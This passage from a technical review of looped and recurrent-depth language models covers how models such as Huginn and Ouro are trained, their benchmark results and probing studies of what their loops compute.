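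Results on GSM8k show that the thoughts can still matter without text targets. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the same maths problems, one asking for a number and the other offering the correct number and a wrong one to choose from. With two options, the share of answers that changed under noise fell from 31.6% to 10.1% over training, much as on ProsQA. When the model had to produce the number, the share rose from 64.1% to 87.4%. A model can sometimes choose between two options without working out the solution, but generating the number without doing so is much harder. The answer format may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two models were trained separately and the choice of wrong options may also have mattered.

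## 2025: recurrent-depth models trained with a random number of loops

Coconut's continuous thoughts became useful only after a curriculum of written steps. Recurrent-depth models don't get that help because their loops don't replace any text, so they have to learn what to do in each loop from the loss on their predictions. Small networks had already learned to solve puzzles this way, and Geiping and colleagues took the main parts of their training method from that work.

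### Deep thinking networks

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) trained convolutional networks that repeat one block of four layers. One task was the prefix sum, in which each output bit gives the parity of all the input bits up to that point, so 1001 becomes 1110. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings with a fixed number of loops. With ten loops, they solved 31% of 40-bit strings, compared with 25% for ordinary networks of the same depth. With more loops at test time, they solved over 90% of longer strings. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 loops solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes, and over 70% with five more loops.

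The loss scored only the final output, so nothing specified what each loop should do. But the targets were unusually informative. The target for a prefix sum includes the parity of every shorter prefix, and the last bit depends on these intermediate results. The target for a maze marks every square of the solution path. By contrast, the transformers that London and Kanade trained on parity got a one-bit target per string and never beat chance. Networks can therefore learn to spread a long computation over many loops without step supervision, at least when partial progress lowers the loss.

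When these networks ran for too many loops, their accuracy collapsed. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this overthinking. The network received the input only once, before the first loop, and they suspected that repeated processing gradually distorted it. To address this, they fed the original input into every loop, a method they called recall.

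They also changed the loss to score the network's output after two phases of training loops. The network runs for a random number of loops without recording gradients, then for a random number with gradients, up to a total of 30. This discourages the network from learning a routine that works only at a particular loop, such as the fifth, and trains the block to improve partial solutions.

Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved about 97% of 512-bit strings with recall and at most a handful without it. The new loss roughly halved the number of loops the networks with recall needed. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 90.3% when training always started from the first loop instead of a random point. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with recall alone solved 83% and those with recall and the new loss solved 97%, while every network without recall failed. The best networks solved 74 out of 100 mazes of size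 201 × 201 after training only on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 loops.

Bansal and colleagues also ran a network for 50 loops on one maze, then replaced its state with its state from a different maze. A network without recall then gave the solution to the other maze, while a network with recall went back to solving the maze in its input. The network with recall also recovered when they set its whole state to zero.

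This complicates the transplant test for recurrent-depth models. If the answer doesn't follow a transplanted state, that is usually taken to mean the model makes little use of the state. But a network with recall can depend on its state and still give its original answer after a transplant, because the remaining loops can rebuild the original state. The swap therefore has to come late, when few loops remain.

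### Path independence

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed that path independence lets some networks benefit from more loops than they had in training. A network is path independent if its state settles into the same long-run behaviour from any starting point.

As a simple example of path independence, suppose the state is a single number s, the input e is 1, and each loop replaces s with (s + e)/2. Starting from 9, the state goes to 5, 3, 2 and 1.5. Starting from 0, it goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Both get closer to 1 with every loop. If each loop instead replaces s with s + e, the state never settles, and its value depends on the start and on the number of loops. If e affects only the starting state and each loop halves s, every start leads to 0, so the final state holds no information about the input.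 A path-independent network therefore needs the input in every loop. Its state can also settle into a repeating cycle, as long as every start leads to the same cycle.

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on two inputs, then run it again on each input starting from the other's final state. They compare the direction of each input's new final state with that of its original one, and a score of 1 means the directions are the same. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze and one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. On 64-bit prefix sums, a network with a score of 0.99 reached 100% accuracy and one with a score of 0.62 reached 67%.

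To test whether path independence causes the higher accuracy, the researchers retrained 12 prefix-sum networks, either starting half of the examples from random noise or varying the number of loops at random. Both changes raised path-independence scores and accuracy, including on strings longer than those in training. Penalizing path independence lowered both.

Path independence doesn't guarantee that a model benefits from looping. A block that ignores its incoming state is perfectly path independent, because it reaches its final state after one loop and stays there.

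### Huginn's loops and the gradient

Geiping and colleagues carried these ideas over to their recurrent-depth language model, which has 3.5 billion parameters and is called Huginn. Let x be the text, P the input layers, R the repeated block, C the output layers and p the prediction. With r loops, the model computes

e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r).

At each position in the text, e and s are vectors of 5,280 numbers. At the start of every loop, a learned matrix called the adapter combines them into one vector of the same size. The input and output layers hold about 1.5 billion parameters and the block another 1.5 billion, with the rest in the embeddings. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the current loop number, but models trained that way couldn't use more loops than they were trained with.

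They drew the number of loops for each training step from a log-normal Poisson distribution:

τ ~ Normal(ln 32 − 1/8, standard deviation 1/2)

r = 1 + Poisson(e^τ).

The number of loops averages about 32 but varies widely. Training took about 47,000 steps, and all processors used the same loop count at each step, so the formula gives a rough estimate of how many steps used each loop count.

| Number of loops | Share of steps | Expected number of steps |
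|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | fewer than one |
| 4 or fewer | 0.1% | 50 |
| 8 or fewer | 1.4% | 680 |
| More than 64 | 6% | 2,700 |

Because backpropagation covers only the last eight loops, the third row is also the share of steps in which the gradient reaches the first loop. All loops use the same weights, so the first loop still changes whenever training updates the later ones. But in more than 98% of steps the gradient treats the state eight loops before the end as a given. If L is the loss and θ stands for the block's weights, the gradient is

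Σ (∂L/∂s_r)(∂s_r/∂s_i)(∂s_i/∂θ), summed over i = r − 7, …, r,

where the last factor counts only the direct effect of the weights in loop i. No term rewards loop 3 for storing a number that becomes useful in loop 25. Training instead teaches the block to take whatever state it receives and improve the prediction within the next few loops, much like the second loss of Bansal and colleagues. Thirty-two loops can then work as a chain of such improvements.

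Cutting off the gradient loses little if the state converges. Suppose each loop halves the effect of any change in its incoming state. A change eight loops before the end then has 1/256 of its original effect on the final state, so the missing terms would be tiny. The input layers still receive a gradient, since e enters every loop.

The random stopping point adds a second requirement. Any loop could be the last, and the block gets no information about which one will be. The state after loop 20 therefore has to be readable by the output layers, in case the model stops there, and also a good starting point for loop 21. No single loop count accounts for more than about 3% of steps, so a block that was useful only at one particular loop would nearly always do badly. This requirement barely applies to the first few loops because training almost never stops there.

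### Two failed runs

Geiping and colleagues abandoned two large training runs before the one that produced Huginn. Both looked reasonable in small-scale tests.

In the first, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical, so the model could not tell tokens apart and the loss soon stopped improving. Attention mixes information between positions, and every loop repeats the mixing. If each loop reduced the differences between positions by 10%, which would do little harm in a single pass, only about 3% of the original differences would remain after 32 loops.

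For the second run, they rescaled the embeddings, replaced addition of the state and the text with a learned adapter, and moved normalisation, which keeps hidden vectors at a standard size, to its usual place. The states again became almost identical at first but recovered after 150 steps, and the loss then fell normally. However, perplexity was the same with 1 loop as with 32, because the model had learned early in training to ignore the incoming state.

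The second failure matters more for answer-only and next-token training. Although the architecture allowed a depth of 132 layers, the model learned to behave like one with eight. Randomizing the loop count did not prevent this, because a prediction that never changes is equally good wherever the model stops. When the model ignores the state, it also cuts the gradient to earlier loops, so training improves only the last pass.

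For the third, successful run, Geiping and colleagues kept the learned adapter and normalised the vectors both before each attention or feed-forward step and after adding its result. They also lowered the peak learning rate to 4 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of its value in the first run. This model soon began to predict better with more loops. Because they made both changes together, it isn't clear whether either alone would have been enough. The training text and the loss provided the same training signal about the loops in the second and third runs, so whether the model came to use them depended on details of optimisation.

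### What 32 loops add

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 795 billion tokens. They also trained a baseline with the same layers but only one pass through the block, and stopped its training at 180 billion tokens. The table compares the two on GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and on two sets of science questions. The first GSM8K figure includes only correct answers in the expected format, and the second also includes correct answers in other formats.

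| Model | Training tokens | Loops | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass baseline | 180 billion | – | 1.8 / 2.2 | 27.0 | 73.2 |
| Huginn | 180 billion | 1 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 23.7 | 54.1 |
| Huginn | 180 billion | 32 | 9.0 / 10.2 | 29.2 | 80.6 |
| Huginn | 795 billion | 1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.1 | 47.1 |
| Huginn | 795 billion | 32 | 34.8 / 42.1 | 38.2 | 93.5 |

The rise on GSM8K from zero to about 40% shows how heavily Huginn depends on its loops. But it overstates what they add, because Huginn almost never had to make a prediction after one loop during training. A model trained for a single pass does better on all three tasks than Huginn does with one loop. Huginn also writes out its reasoning in this test, running 32 loops for every token. The loops make the written reasoning far better, but the result doesn't show that they could replace it.

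At 180 billion training tokens, Huginn with 32 loops scored about five times as high on GSM8K as the single-pass baseline, but it also used much more compute. By the usual estimate, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter and a backward pass four. Huginn's average training step runs 13.5 billion parameters' worth of layers forward and backward and another 36 billion forward only, or about 8.5 times the baseline's computation per token. At inference, 32 loops take about 16 times the baseline's computation. A deeper ordinary model with the same compute might have closed the gap, but Geiping and colleagues had the resources for only one large run.

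They describe the advantage over the baseline as especially large on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge and smaller on tasks that need simple recall, such as SciQ. Their GSM8K figures fit this description, but the advantage is larger on SciQ (7 points) than on ARC-Challenge (2 points).

When run with one loop, Huginn hardly improved between 180 billion and 795 billion training tokens. Geiping and colleagues conclude that all the later improvement was in the repeated block and none in the input and output layers. But during training, the output layers almost never received a state after only one loop, so this test might miss improvement in the input and output layers.

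Accuracy levels off after fewer loops on easier tasks. On SciQ, it was 84.8% with 4 loops, 91.5% with 8, 93.6% with 16 and 93.5% with 32. On GSM8K, it kept rising well beyond 8 loops. On HellaSwag, accuracy is close to its peak after 8 loops in the paper's plot, but the paper's table lists 45.1% with 8 loops and 65.2% with 32. The table's rows may use different scoring rules.

The number of useful loops also depends on how many examples the prompt contains. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. More context gives each loop more material to combine, which may explain the difference.

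Geiping and colleagues also let Huginn stop looping once its predicted probabilities barely changed from one loop to the next. This needed no further training, and the model's score on a conversation benchmark fell only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56 out of 10. They report that Huginn is path independent, since its states follow similar trajectories from different random starts.

### Scoring every loop

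Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, instead trained two models, called Ouro, that repeat the entire stack of layers four times and make a prediction after every loop. A small addition to the network, the exit gate, learns how much each prediction should count.

After loop t, the gate gives a probability λ_t of stopping there. The probability of stopping first at loop t is λ_t multiplied by the chance of having passed all earlier loops, and the last loop takes what remains. With λ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the four loops get weights p_t of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. If ℓ_t is the next-token loss after loop t, the training loss for one token is

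Σ_t p_t ℓ_t − β H(p), where H(p) = −Σ_t p_t ln p_t.

H is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all four are equal. Without this term, the weights shift towards the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight, which trains them more and improves them further. Attention weights can reinforce themselves in the same way.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the entropy term favors spreading weight evenly across the loops. For fixed losses, the best weights are proportional to exp(−ℓ_t/β), where ℓ_t is the loss after loop t. Suppose the losses after the four loops are 2.50, 2.42, 2.40 and 2.39. With β = 0.1, the best weights are 11%, 25%, 30% and 34%. With β = 0.05, the value Zhu and colleagues used for most of training, the first loop's weight falls to 4% and the last loop's rises to 40%.

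Like Ouro's, Huginn's training loss, averaged over the random loop counts, is a weighted sum of the losses after different numbers of loops. Huginn's weights are fixed in advance and each training step samples one term of the sum, while Ouro's training computes every term and learns the weights. They differ most in how they treat the first loop, which has a weight of about one in 80,000 in Huginn's loss. Ouro's early loops aren't extra steps in the strict sense, because the loss is also computed on their predictions. The target is still the next word of the text, which contains no information about intermediate results.

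Scoring early loops gives them a direct gradient, but it could also favour quick answers over methods that need more loops to succeed. Bansal and colleagues saw a hint of this in preliminary tests, where they weighted the loss more heavily at later loops to penalise slow solutions. With this weighting, accuracy on 512-bit strings was 72%, and the networks solved none of the 59 × 59 mazes. Ouro weights its loops differently and is trained on language modelling, so this result is only a reason to check whether its loss has the same effect.

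A second stage of training freezes the language model and adjusts the gate alone. If loop t lowers the loss on a token by I, the gate's target for the probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 (I − 0.005)),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. No improvement at all gives 0.44, which is also the lowest value the target can take. Even when a loop is useless, then, the gate learns only a mild preference for stopping. The user's threshold on the accumulated stopping probability settles how many loops the model runs.

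Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. They reduced the number to four after 3 trillion tokens and suspect that gradients passing through many loops had amplified small disturbances. Total depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the larger Ouro model trained stably with four passes through 48 layers, which make 192 layers, as do eight passes through 24. However, that model also had larger batches and a smaller β. Huginn's cut-off after eight loops limits the gradient to 32 layers in the repeated block.

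After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, the smaller Ouro model (1.4 billion parameters) was close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model (4 billion) on many benchmarks. Ouro scored higher on GSM8K (78.9% vs. 72.9%) and the MATH500 problem set (82.4% vs. 59.6%), but lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.4% vs. 73.2%).

Ouro has fewer parameters than that Qwen model but doesn't take less computation to run, since four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much as one pass through 5.6 billion. It did take less computation to train, because Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The difference in data makes it hard to attribute the benchmark scores to the loops. Ouro's last pretraining stage included 300 billion tokens rich in questions with written solutions, which could account for much of the gap on MATH500.

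In their controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, but the looped models were better at combining facts. That fits the architecture, since looping adds serial depth without adding parameters that could store more facts.

### Adding loops to pretrained models

In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) added loops to TinyLlama, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, three ordinary models with about a billion parameters each. This is possible because every transformer layer adds its result to a running vector, so the layers' inputs and outputs have a similar format and an earlier layer can use the output of a later one.

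They kept the first four of TinyLlama's 22 layers as input layers, the last four as output layers and the eight before those as the repeated block. They discarded the other six, keeping 73% of the non-embedding parameters. They largely followed Huginn's training method but gradually raised the average number of loops, which saved computation and slightly lowered the loss for a given amount of text. This curriculum changes only the depth, and there are no written steps to replace.

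Pretrained weights made loops much easier to learn. McLeish and colleagues compared a looped model built from Llama's layers with one that started from random weights. After 1,000 training steps, the Llama-based model was already more accurate when run with more loops, while the randomly initialised model was still near chance at every loop count. They extrapolated the loss curves and estimated that the randomly initialised model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. Goyal and colleagues conjectured that ordinary pretraining biases models towards quick computation. If it does, the bias didn't stop the Llama-based model from learning to use loops.

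The next table shows results for TinyLlama after training on 52 billion more tokens. The first half was web text, meant to repair the damage from removing layers, and the second half mixed web text with general and mathematical instruction data. The looped version averaged four loops in training.

| Model | Loops at inference | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped TinyLlama | 1 | 26.5 | 9.7 | 31.6 | 36.2 |
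| Looped TinyLlama | 32 | 51.2 | 14.2 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Original TinyLlama | – | 45.2 | 12.8 | 36.5 | 44.4 |

With one loop, this model still solves a quarter of the GSM8K problems, while Huginn solves none. This model was trained with an average of four loops, which makes single-loop training steps far more common. The result therefore supports the view that Huginn scored zero largely because so little of its training used one loop. Increasing the loops from one to 32 raises this model's score by 25 points.

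The looped model scores 6 points higher than the original on GSM8K and about 1 point higher on the other tests. There is no clear gain on MATH, because the original scored 14.4 without the first half of the extra training. Without the repair phase, the looped model scored only 32.7 on ARC-Challenge. At 32 loops, the looped model passes each token through 264 layers, 12 times as many as the original.

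McLeish and colleagues also plotted accuracy against training compute for models trained on 50 billion tokens of mathematical text. The looped models did about as well as ordinary ones at small budgets and kept improving after the ordinary models had levelled off. Comparing models at equal compute is better than comparing them at equal parameter counts. But all the models were trained on the same text, so the curves for the ordinary models end at a lower budget. The looped models have their largest advantage beyond that point, where the plot has no ordinary model with equal compute. A larger ordinary model would be the natural comparison.

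### Equal compute

By 2026, the main objection to the reported gains from looping was that they mixed the benefit of the architecture with the benefit of extra computation. *SMELT*, a study of looped models from September 2026, makes this objection, pointing out that most earlier work compared looped models with ordinary ones of the same parameter count.

A single baseline can't always match a looped model's compute in both training and inference. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares an Ouro-style looped model with an ordinary model of 72 layers and 3.9 billion parameters, which uses as much compute at inference as three loops of the looped model. The looped model trains with four loops, so it uses 1.4 times as much training compute as this baseline, and four times as much as an ordinary model with its own parameter count.

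When researchers match compute, the benefit of looping depends on the task. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that in earlier comparisons, each at a single training budget, looped models consistently had higher validation loss and less factual knowledge than ordinary models, but equalled or beat them on reasoning benchmarks. One plausible reason is that predicting most words in ordinary text depends more on stored knowledge than on long computations, so the average loss gives little weight to the cases where depth helps.

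*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) provides the strongest comparison at scale. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so it can have many parameters without using them all at once. After training on trillions of tokens with equal compute, the looped model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning benchmarks. Looping therefore reduced the number of parameters, and so the memory, needed to reach those scores, but not the compute.

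When the number of parameters is fixed, a larger training budget can go towards more loops or more text. *Parcae* (2026) measured the best balance in models with 140 million and 370 million parameters. The best average loop count grew in proportion to the budget to the power 0.40, and the best amount of text in proportion to the budget to the power 0.78. With ten times the budget, the best balance would be about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as much text. At inference, the gains from further loops levelled off predictably at both model sizes.

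## 2025 and 2026: what the learned loops compute

Huginn's training made its loops useful without specifying what each one should compute. The block might work through a problem in order, completing one step per loop and passing the result to the next. It might instead form a rough answer in the first few loops and refine it until it stops changing, or it might do something else.

A model that solves a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1 one step at a time should represent 6 before 7, and changing the 6 to a 5 partway through should change its answer to 6. A model that refines an estimate should favor 7 early on and become more confident in it, and may never represent 6. The step-by-step model should fail when it has fewer loops than the problem has steps. The refining model should have a usable estimate at almost any point, with each further loop improving it less.

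Both kinds of computation can end in a state that no longer changes, so convergence alone can't show which kind took place. For example, suppose a model has to mark every point it can reach in a graph, and each loop marks the neighbours of points already marked. If it starts at one end of a chain of five points, it needs four loops in strict sequence, and later loops change nothing.

### Convergence, orbits and drifts

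Geiping and colleagues measured how far each token's state was from the state it reached after 128 loops. Some tokens settled much sooner than others, even though training used the same loop count for every token in a sequence. In one user's question, the states settled especially slowly on the key words, "really wronged". Three identical dots in a row behaved in three different ways, so the speed depends on context as well as on the token.

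They then plotted individual trajectories along the six directions in which the states varied most. For many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point. In a GSM8K problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state at the "3" orbited. At the word "wrong" in the earlier question, the state drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could help with arithmetic, since ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic sometimes develop periodic patterns. They also suggest that the model could use a drift to count loops. But they saw orbits on words such as "makes" and "thinks" too, and they didn't disturb an orbit to see whether the answer changed, so the function of the orbits remains a guess.

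Orbits are also uncommon. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point. Each layer of the block settles at its own point, so after convergence the hidden state repeats the same short cycle in every loop, with nearly the same attention patterns. Huginn, Parcae and a looped Llama settled quickly, while Ouro, which doesn't receive the text again at every loop, kept drifting.

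Blayney and colleagues also trained probes on Huginn's hidden states to pick the answers to easy science questions. Accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. Refinement would produce this curve, but a short sequential computation could too. Once a state reaches an exact fixed point, further loops can't add anything, because the same block receives the same inputs and returns the same output.

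The time a model takes to settle is a poor measure of how much reasoning a question needs. When looping stopped once predictions barely changed, Huginn took 3.5 more loops on average for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. One possible reason is that a discussion of morals has many reasonable next words, whose probabilities take longer to stabilise. The second part (2026) of the series *Towards Looped Models Done Right* also found that later tokens in Huginn can settle before earlier ones, counting a token as settled when its state changes by less than 2% in a loop.

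### Looking for the 6 before the 7

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked directly for intermediate results. They gave Huginn 2,000 problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. To suppress written reasoning, they told it to return only the answer and showed it four examples that did so. With 16 loops, Huginn solved 19% of the problems.

They read the hidden states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes a state through Huginn's two final layers. The two methods gave opposite results. With the logit lens, the top five tokens often included numbers for states from the block's first three layers, but almost never for states from the fourth. One fourth-layer state yielded "inc", "unity" and "friendships". With the coda lens, that same state yielded "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2", while states from the first two layers yielded almost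 no numbers.

These jumps recur in every loop, so they don't mark steps in a calculation. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output is unusual because both the next loop and the final layers have to use it. The separate fixed points that Blayney and colleagues found would also produce such jumps, even after the model had finished any useful work.

To follow the calculation, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. At each loop, they recorded how both digits ranked among the possible next tokens, using the layer that each lens read best. Both digits rose quickly in the first few loops and the final answer generally ranked higher, whereas the intermediate result should have risen first if Huginn worked in order. In most examples, the intermediate result briefly ranked higher around the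 sixth loop, a reversal that Lu and colleagues left for later work.

The comparison token was the word "the", which is a weak control. Once a model predicts that a number comes next, every digit should rise above "the", whether or not it plays a part in the calculation. Comparing against a digit unrelated to the problem would have shown whether the model favored the intermediate result over other digits. The problems are also very short. A single pass through four layers might complete both small operations, and comparing loops would then miss the order of the operations.

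Lu and colleagues also tested Huginn on GSM8K with written reasoning suppressed.

| Loops | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 3.11 | 4.47 | 4.78 | 4.93 | 4.70 | 4.93 | 4.62 |

Huginn solved 24 more of the 1,319 problems with 32 loops than with 4, and the differences beyond 8 loops are too small to distinguish from noise. With written reasoning, accuracy was 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly the scoring treats the answer's format. These accuracy results are stronger evidence than the rankings because they don't depend on any method of reading hidden states. Huginn's computation in 256 loops can't replace the written steps of a typical GSM8K solution.

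Loops still matter a great deal when Huginn does write out its reasoning. A possible explanation comes from *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a study of a looped code model, which proposes that the text breaks the problem into steps and the loops refine the representation behind each step. The code model worked best with a single additional loop, and its attention heads became more alike from loop to loop.

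### Intermediate results in another form

A hidden state can contain a 6 without making the token "6" likely, because some directions of the state don't affect the output layer's result. Lu and colleagues accept this, and write that their results don't rule out hidden reasoning that is subtler or more spread out than their tools can detect. They recommend activation patching, and the transplant test is one form of it. The transplant would have to come late, because Huginn receives the text in every loop.

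*Inside the Loop* (2026) tested a looped model on following a permutation, a list in which each entry points to another, for several hops. Every intermediate result in this task is known, but training did not supervise the intermediate steps. In most training runs, the model took about one hop per loop when it had enough loops, and packed several hops into a loop when it didn't. Linear probes recovered the intermediate positions from the hidden states, and patching showed that the model used them.

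Looped models can therefore learn to carry out steps in order without supervision on each step. Looping also made the procedure easier to learn. Ordinary models with the same total depth and eight times as many parameters failed under the same training. They succeeded only with a lower learning rate or with supervision of their intermediate layers, so their failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

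This result makes the objection to the logit lens more plausible, but it doesn't show that Huginn works the same way. Following a permutation requires a definite number of hops, and any wrong hop makes the answer wrong. Huginn learned from ordinary text, code and mathematics, much of which includes written intermediate steps. Its next-token loss probably seldom rewarded a long hidden calculation, because the next written step was usually only a short calculation away.

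### Telling right trajectories from wrong ones

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, tested whether Huginn's hidden states differ between right and wrong answers. They ran the model 100 times, from different random initial states, on each of a set of grade-school maths problems from SVAMP and short Python tasks from MBPP. Among problems with both right and wrong answers, the trajectories that led to right answers lay closer together than those that led to wrong ones. States converged faster on the maths problems, which need only two or three operations, than on the programming tasks.

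They then trained a classifier to predict from a trajectory whether the answer was right. They measured its ROC-AUC, which is the probability that, given two random trajectories, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, it scores the right one higher. Guessing would give 0.5. With enough loops, the classifier reached nearly 1.0 on SVAMP and about 0.8 on MBPP. Its performance rose over the first loops and then levelled off, much as probe accuracy did for Blayney and colleagues.

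The hidden states evidently carry a strong signal about correctness, but it could have several origins. Each trajectory covers the answer tokens Huginn generated, so different answers necessarily produce different states. A classifier that compares trajectories across problems can also score well by recognising easy problems. Problem difficulty can't explain the differences in the plots, which compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, but it could still contribute to the classifier's scores.

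Du and colleagues interpret the large changes in the first loops as exploration, possibly including search or backtracking, and the smaller later changes as refinement. But any process that converges changes most at the beginning, whether or not it explores alternatives. They also found useful correctness signals in the layers of ordinary language models, so such signals don't depend on looping. The classifier is practical for choosing among several attempts, but the trajectories it separates could come from either working through steps in order or refining an estimate.

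### One hop per loop

Small models trained on a single task show more clearly what a model can learn from a loss on the final output. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) repeated one transformer layer in models with about a million parameters or fewer. The model ran a random number of loops on each training example, and the loss depended only on the answer after the last loop.

The first task is to decide whether a directed path leads from one point of a graph to another. The second is to evaluate nested logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". In the third, the model reads shuffled sentences about parents and children, along with irrelevant sentences, and decides whether a proposed relation between two people is correct.

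| Task | Training problems | Training loops | Effect of more loops | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths in graphs | 1–5 hops | 5–8 | Jump from chance to near 100% once loops equal hops | 100% at 8 hops, chance at 10 |
| Nested logic | Depth 1–8 | 4–16 | Gradual rise | Over 90% at depth 14 |
| Family relations | Chains of 2–5 | 1–12 | From 69.8% to 81.7% on chains of 5 | At least 66% on chains of 6 and 7, near chance at 9 |

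On the graph task, the model clearly needs its loops in sequence, but its design guarantees part of this. A mask lets each point attend only to itself and its neighbours, so information can travel at most one hop per loop. After three loops, information from the start of a four-hop path cannot have reached the end. The model still had to learn a block that passes the information on without losing it, and the learned block worked for paths longer than any in training.

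At 10 hops the model's accuracy fell to chance, even with up to 20 loops available, so it had not learned a procedure that works at every length. The limit was partly due to width. A model with hidden vectors of 256 numbers instead of 128 solved 84% of 10-hop problems, but none of the models solved 12-hop problems.

Accuracy on all three tasks stayed level when the model ran for more loops than in training, up to 20 on graphs and family relations and 24 on logic. A learned gate helps to explain this, since it initially keeps 88% of the old state at every loop and so tends to preserve a result once the model has reached it. Chen also gives the block the loop number as an input, which had stopped Geiping and colleagues' test models from using extra loops. In Chen's model, replacing the untrained loop numbers with zeros, random values or the last trained number changed accuracy by at most half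 a point.

The looped model clearly outperformed ordinary transformers only on the graph task. On graph problems harder than those in training, it averaged 75%, compared with 57% for a fixed-depth transformer. On logic and family relations, fixed-depth models with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters matched it or beat it by up to two points. The gradual gains there may reflect sequential computation, but Chen did not probe the states for intermediate results.

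### Asking for the answer too early

Chen also tested what happens when the loss scores the answer after every loop. If ℓ_t is the loss after loop t and T is the last loop, the combined loss is

L = (1 − α) ℓ_T + (α/T) Σ_t ℓ_t.

Only the final answer counts when α = 0, and every loop counts equally when α = 1. These are the wider model's results on graphs, as percentages averaged over five runs.

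| α | 12-hop problems after one loop | 10-hop problems with enough loops | Training accuracy, averaged over loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 84 | 87.6 |
| 0.1 | 69.4 | 50 | 94.1 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 51 | 96.9 |

After one loop, the mask makes it impossible to determine whether a 12-hop path exists, so any accuracy above 50% must come from a shortcut, such as guessing from the number of edges in the graph. Models trained to answer early learned such shortcuts and lost the ability to follow 10-hop paths, even when α was only 0.1. Making the models wider improved their training accuracy but did not help them follow longer paths.

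The extra loss trains every loop to give the final answer, so it isn't step supervision. Training each loop to give the correct partial result might well have helped. When only the last loop was scored, paths had at most five hops and the model ran for at least five loops, so it was never trained to answer before the information could arrive. This probably matters as much as the absence of intermediate losses. The result strengthens the concern about losses like Ouro's, though many useful predictions in language modelling need only one loop.

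### Layers in random order

Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, removed the fixed order of layers inside the loop. Their models hold a small pool of layers, usually two, and draw one at random for each example at every step, in training and at inference. Sixteen steps with two layers allow 65,536 orders. No layer can specialise in, say, the third step of a calculation, because it could be drawn at any point. This setup favours layers that can improve whatever state they receive, though the state could still record how far the calculation has got.

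On Maze-Hard, the training loss depended only on the final output. A model trained with 16 steps solved 82.9% of 1,000 test mazes with 16 steps and 87.1% with 24. Models trained with 12 and 20 steps also improved when run for more steps than in training, then levelled off. The gain is larger than the variation between random layer orders, but the test mazes were also used to check the model during training, which may have raised all the scores slightly.

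The same kind of model gained nothing from extra steps when classifying small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It stayed stable up to 24 steps when trained with 16, but when trained with 8 it remained stable at 12 and then got worse. In the 16-step model, the hidden states of different classes continued to separate beyond the training depth while accuracy hardly changed, so refinement can continue in the hidden states after it stops affecting the answer. On Zebra logic puzzles, accuracy rose steeply up to the training depth of 16 and was still high at 20, but it did not improve steadily.

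Results on two other tasks, Sudoku-Extreme and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, come from a different training signal. Mohamud and Ravanelli ran the model for up to 32 rounds and scored the answer after each, passing the state between rounds but not the gradient. Extra steps per round raised Sudoku accuracy from 87.2% to 89.2%, but going from 15 to 21 steps left ARC-AGI-1 accuracy at 43.8%. Another version of the model scored 47.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with all 32 rounds and 45.8% with only two, so the first two rounds accounted for most of its accuracy.

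Without the loss after every round, the Sudoku model memorised its training puzzles and generalised poorly. Chen found the reverse on graphs. A likely reason is that a partly solved Sudoku already contains many correct cells, so scoring it early can reward real progress, whereas scoring an early yes-or-no answer about a distant point in a graph rewards only guessing.

### Which tasks reward iteration

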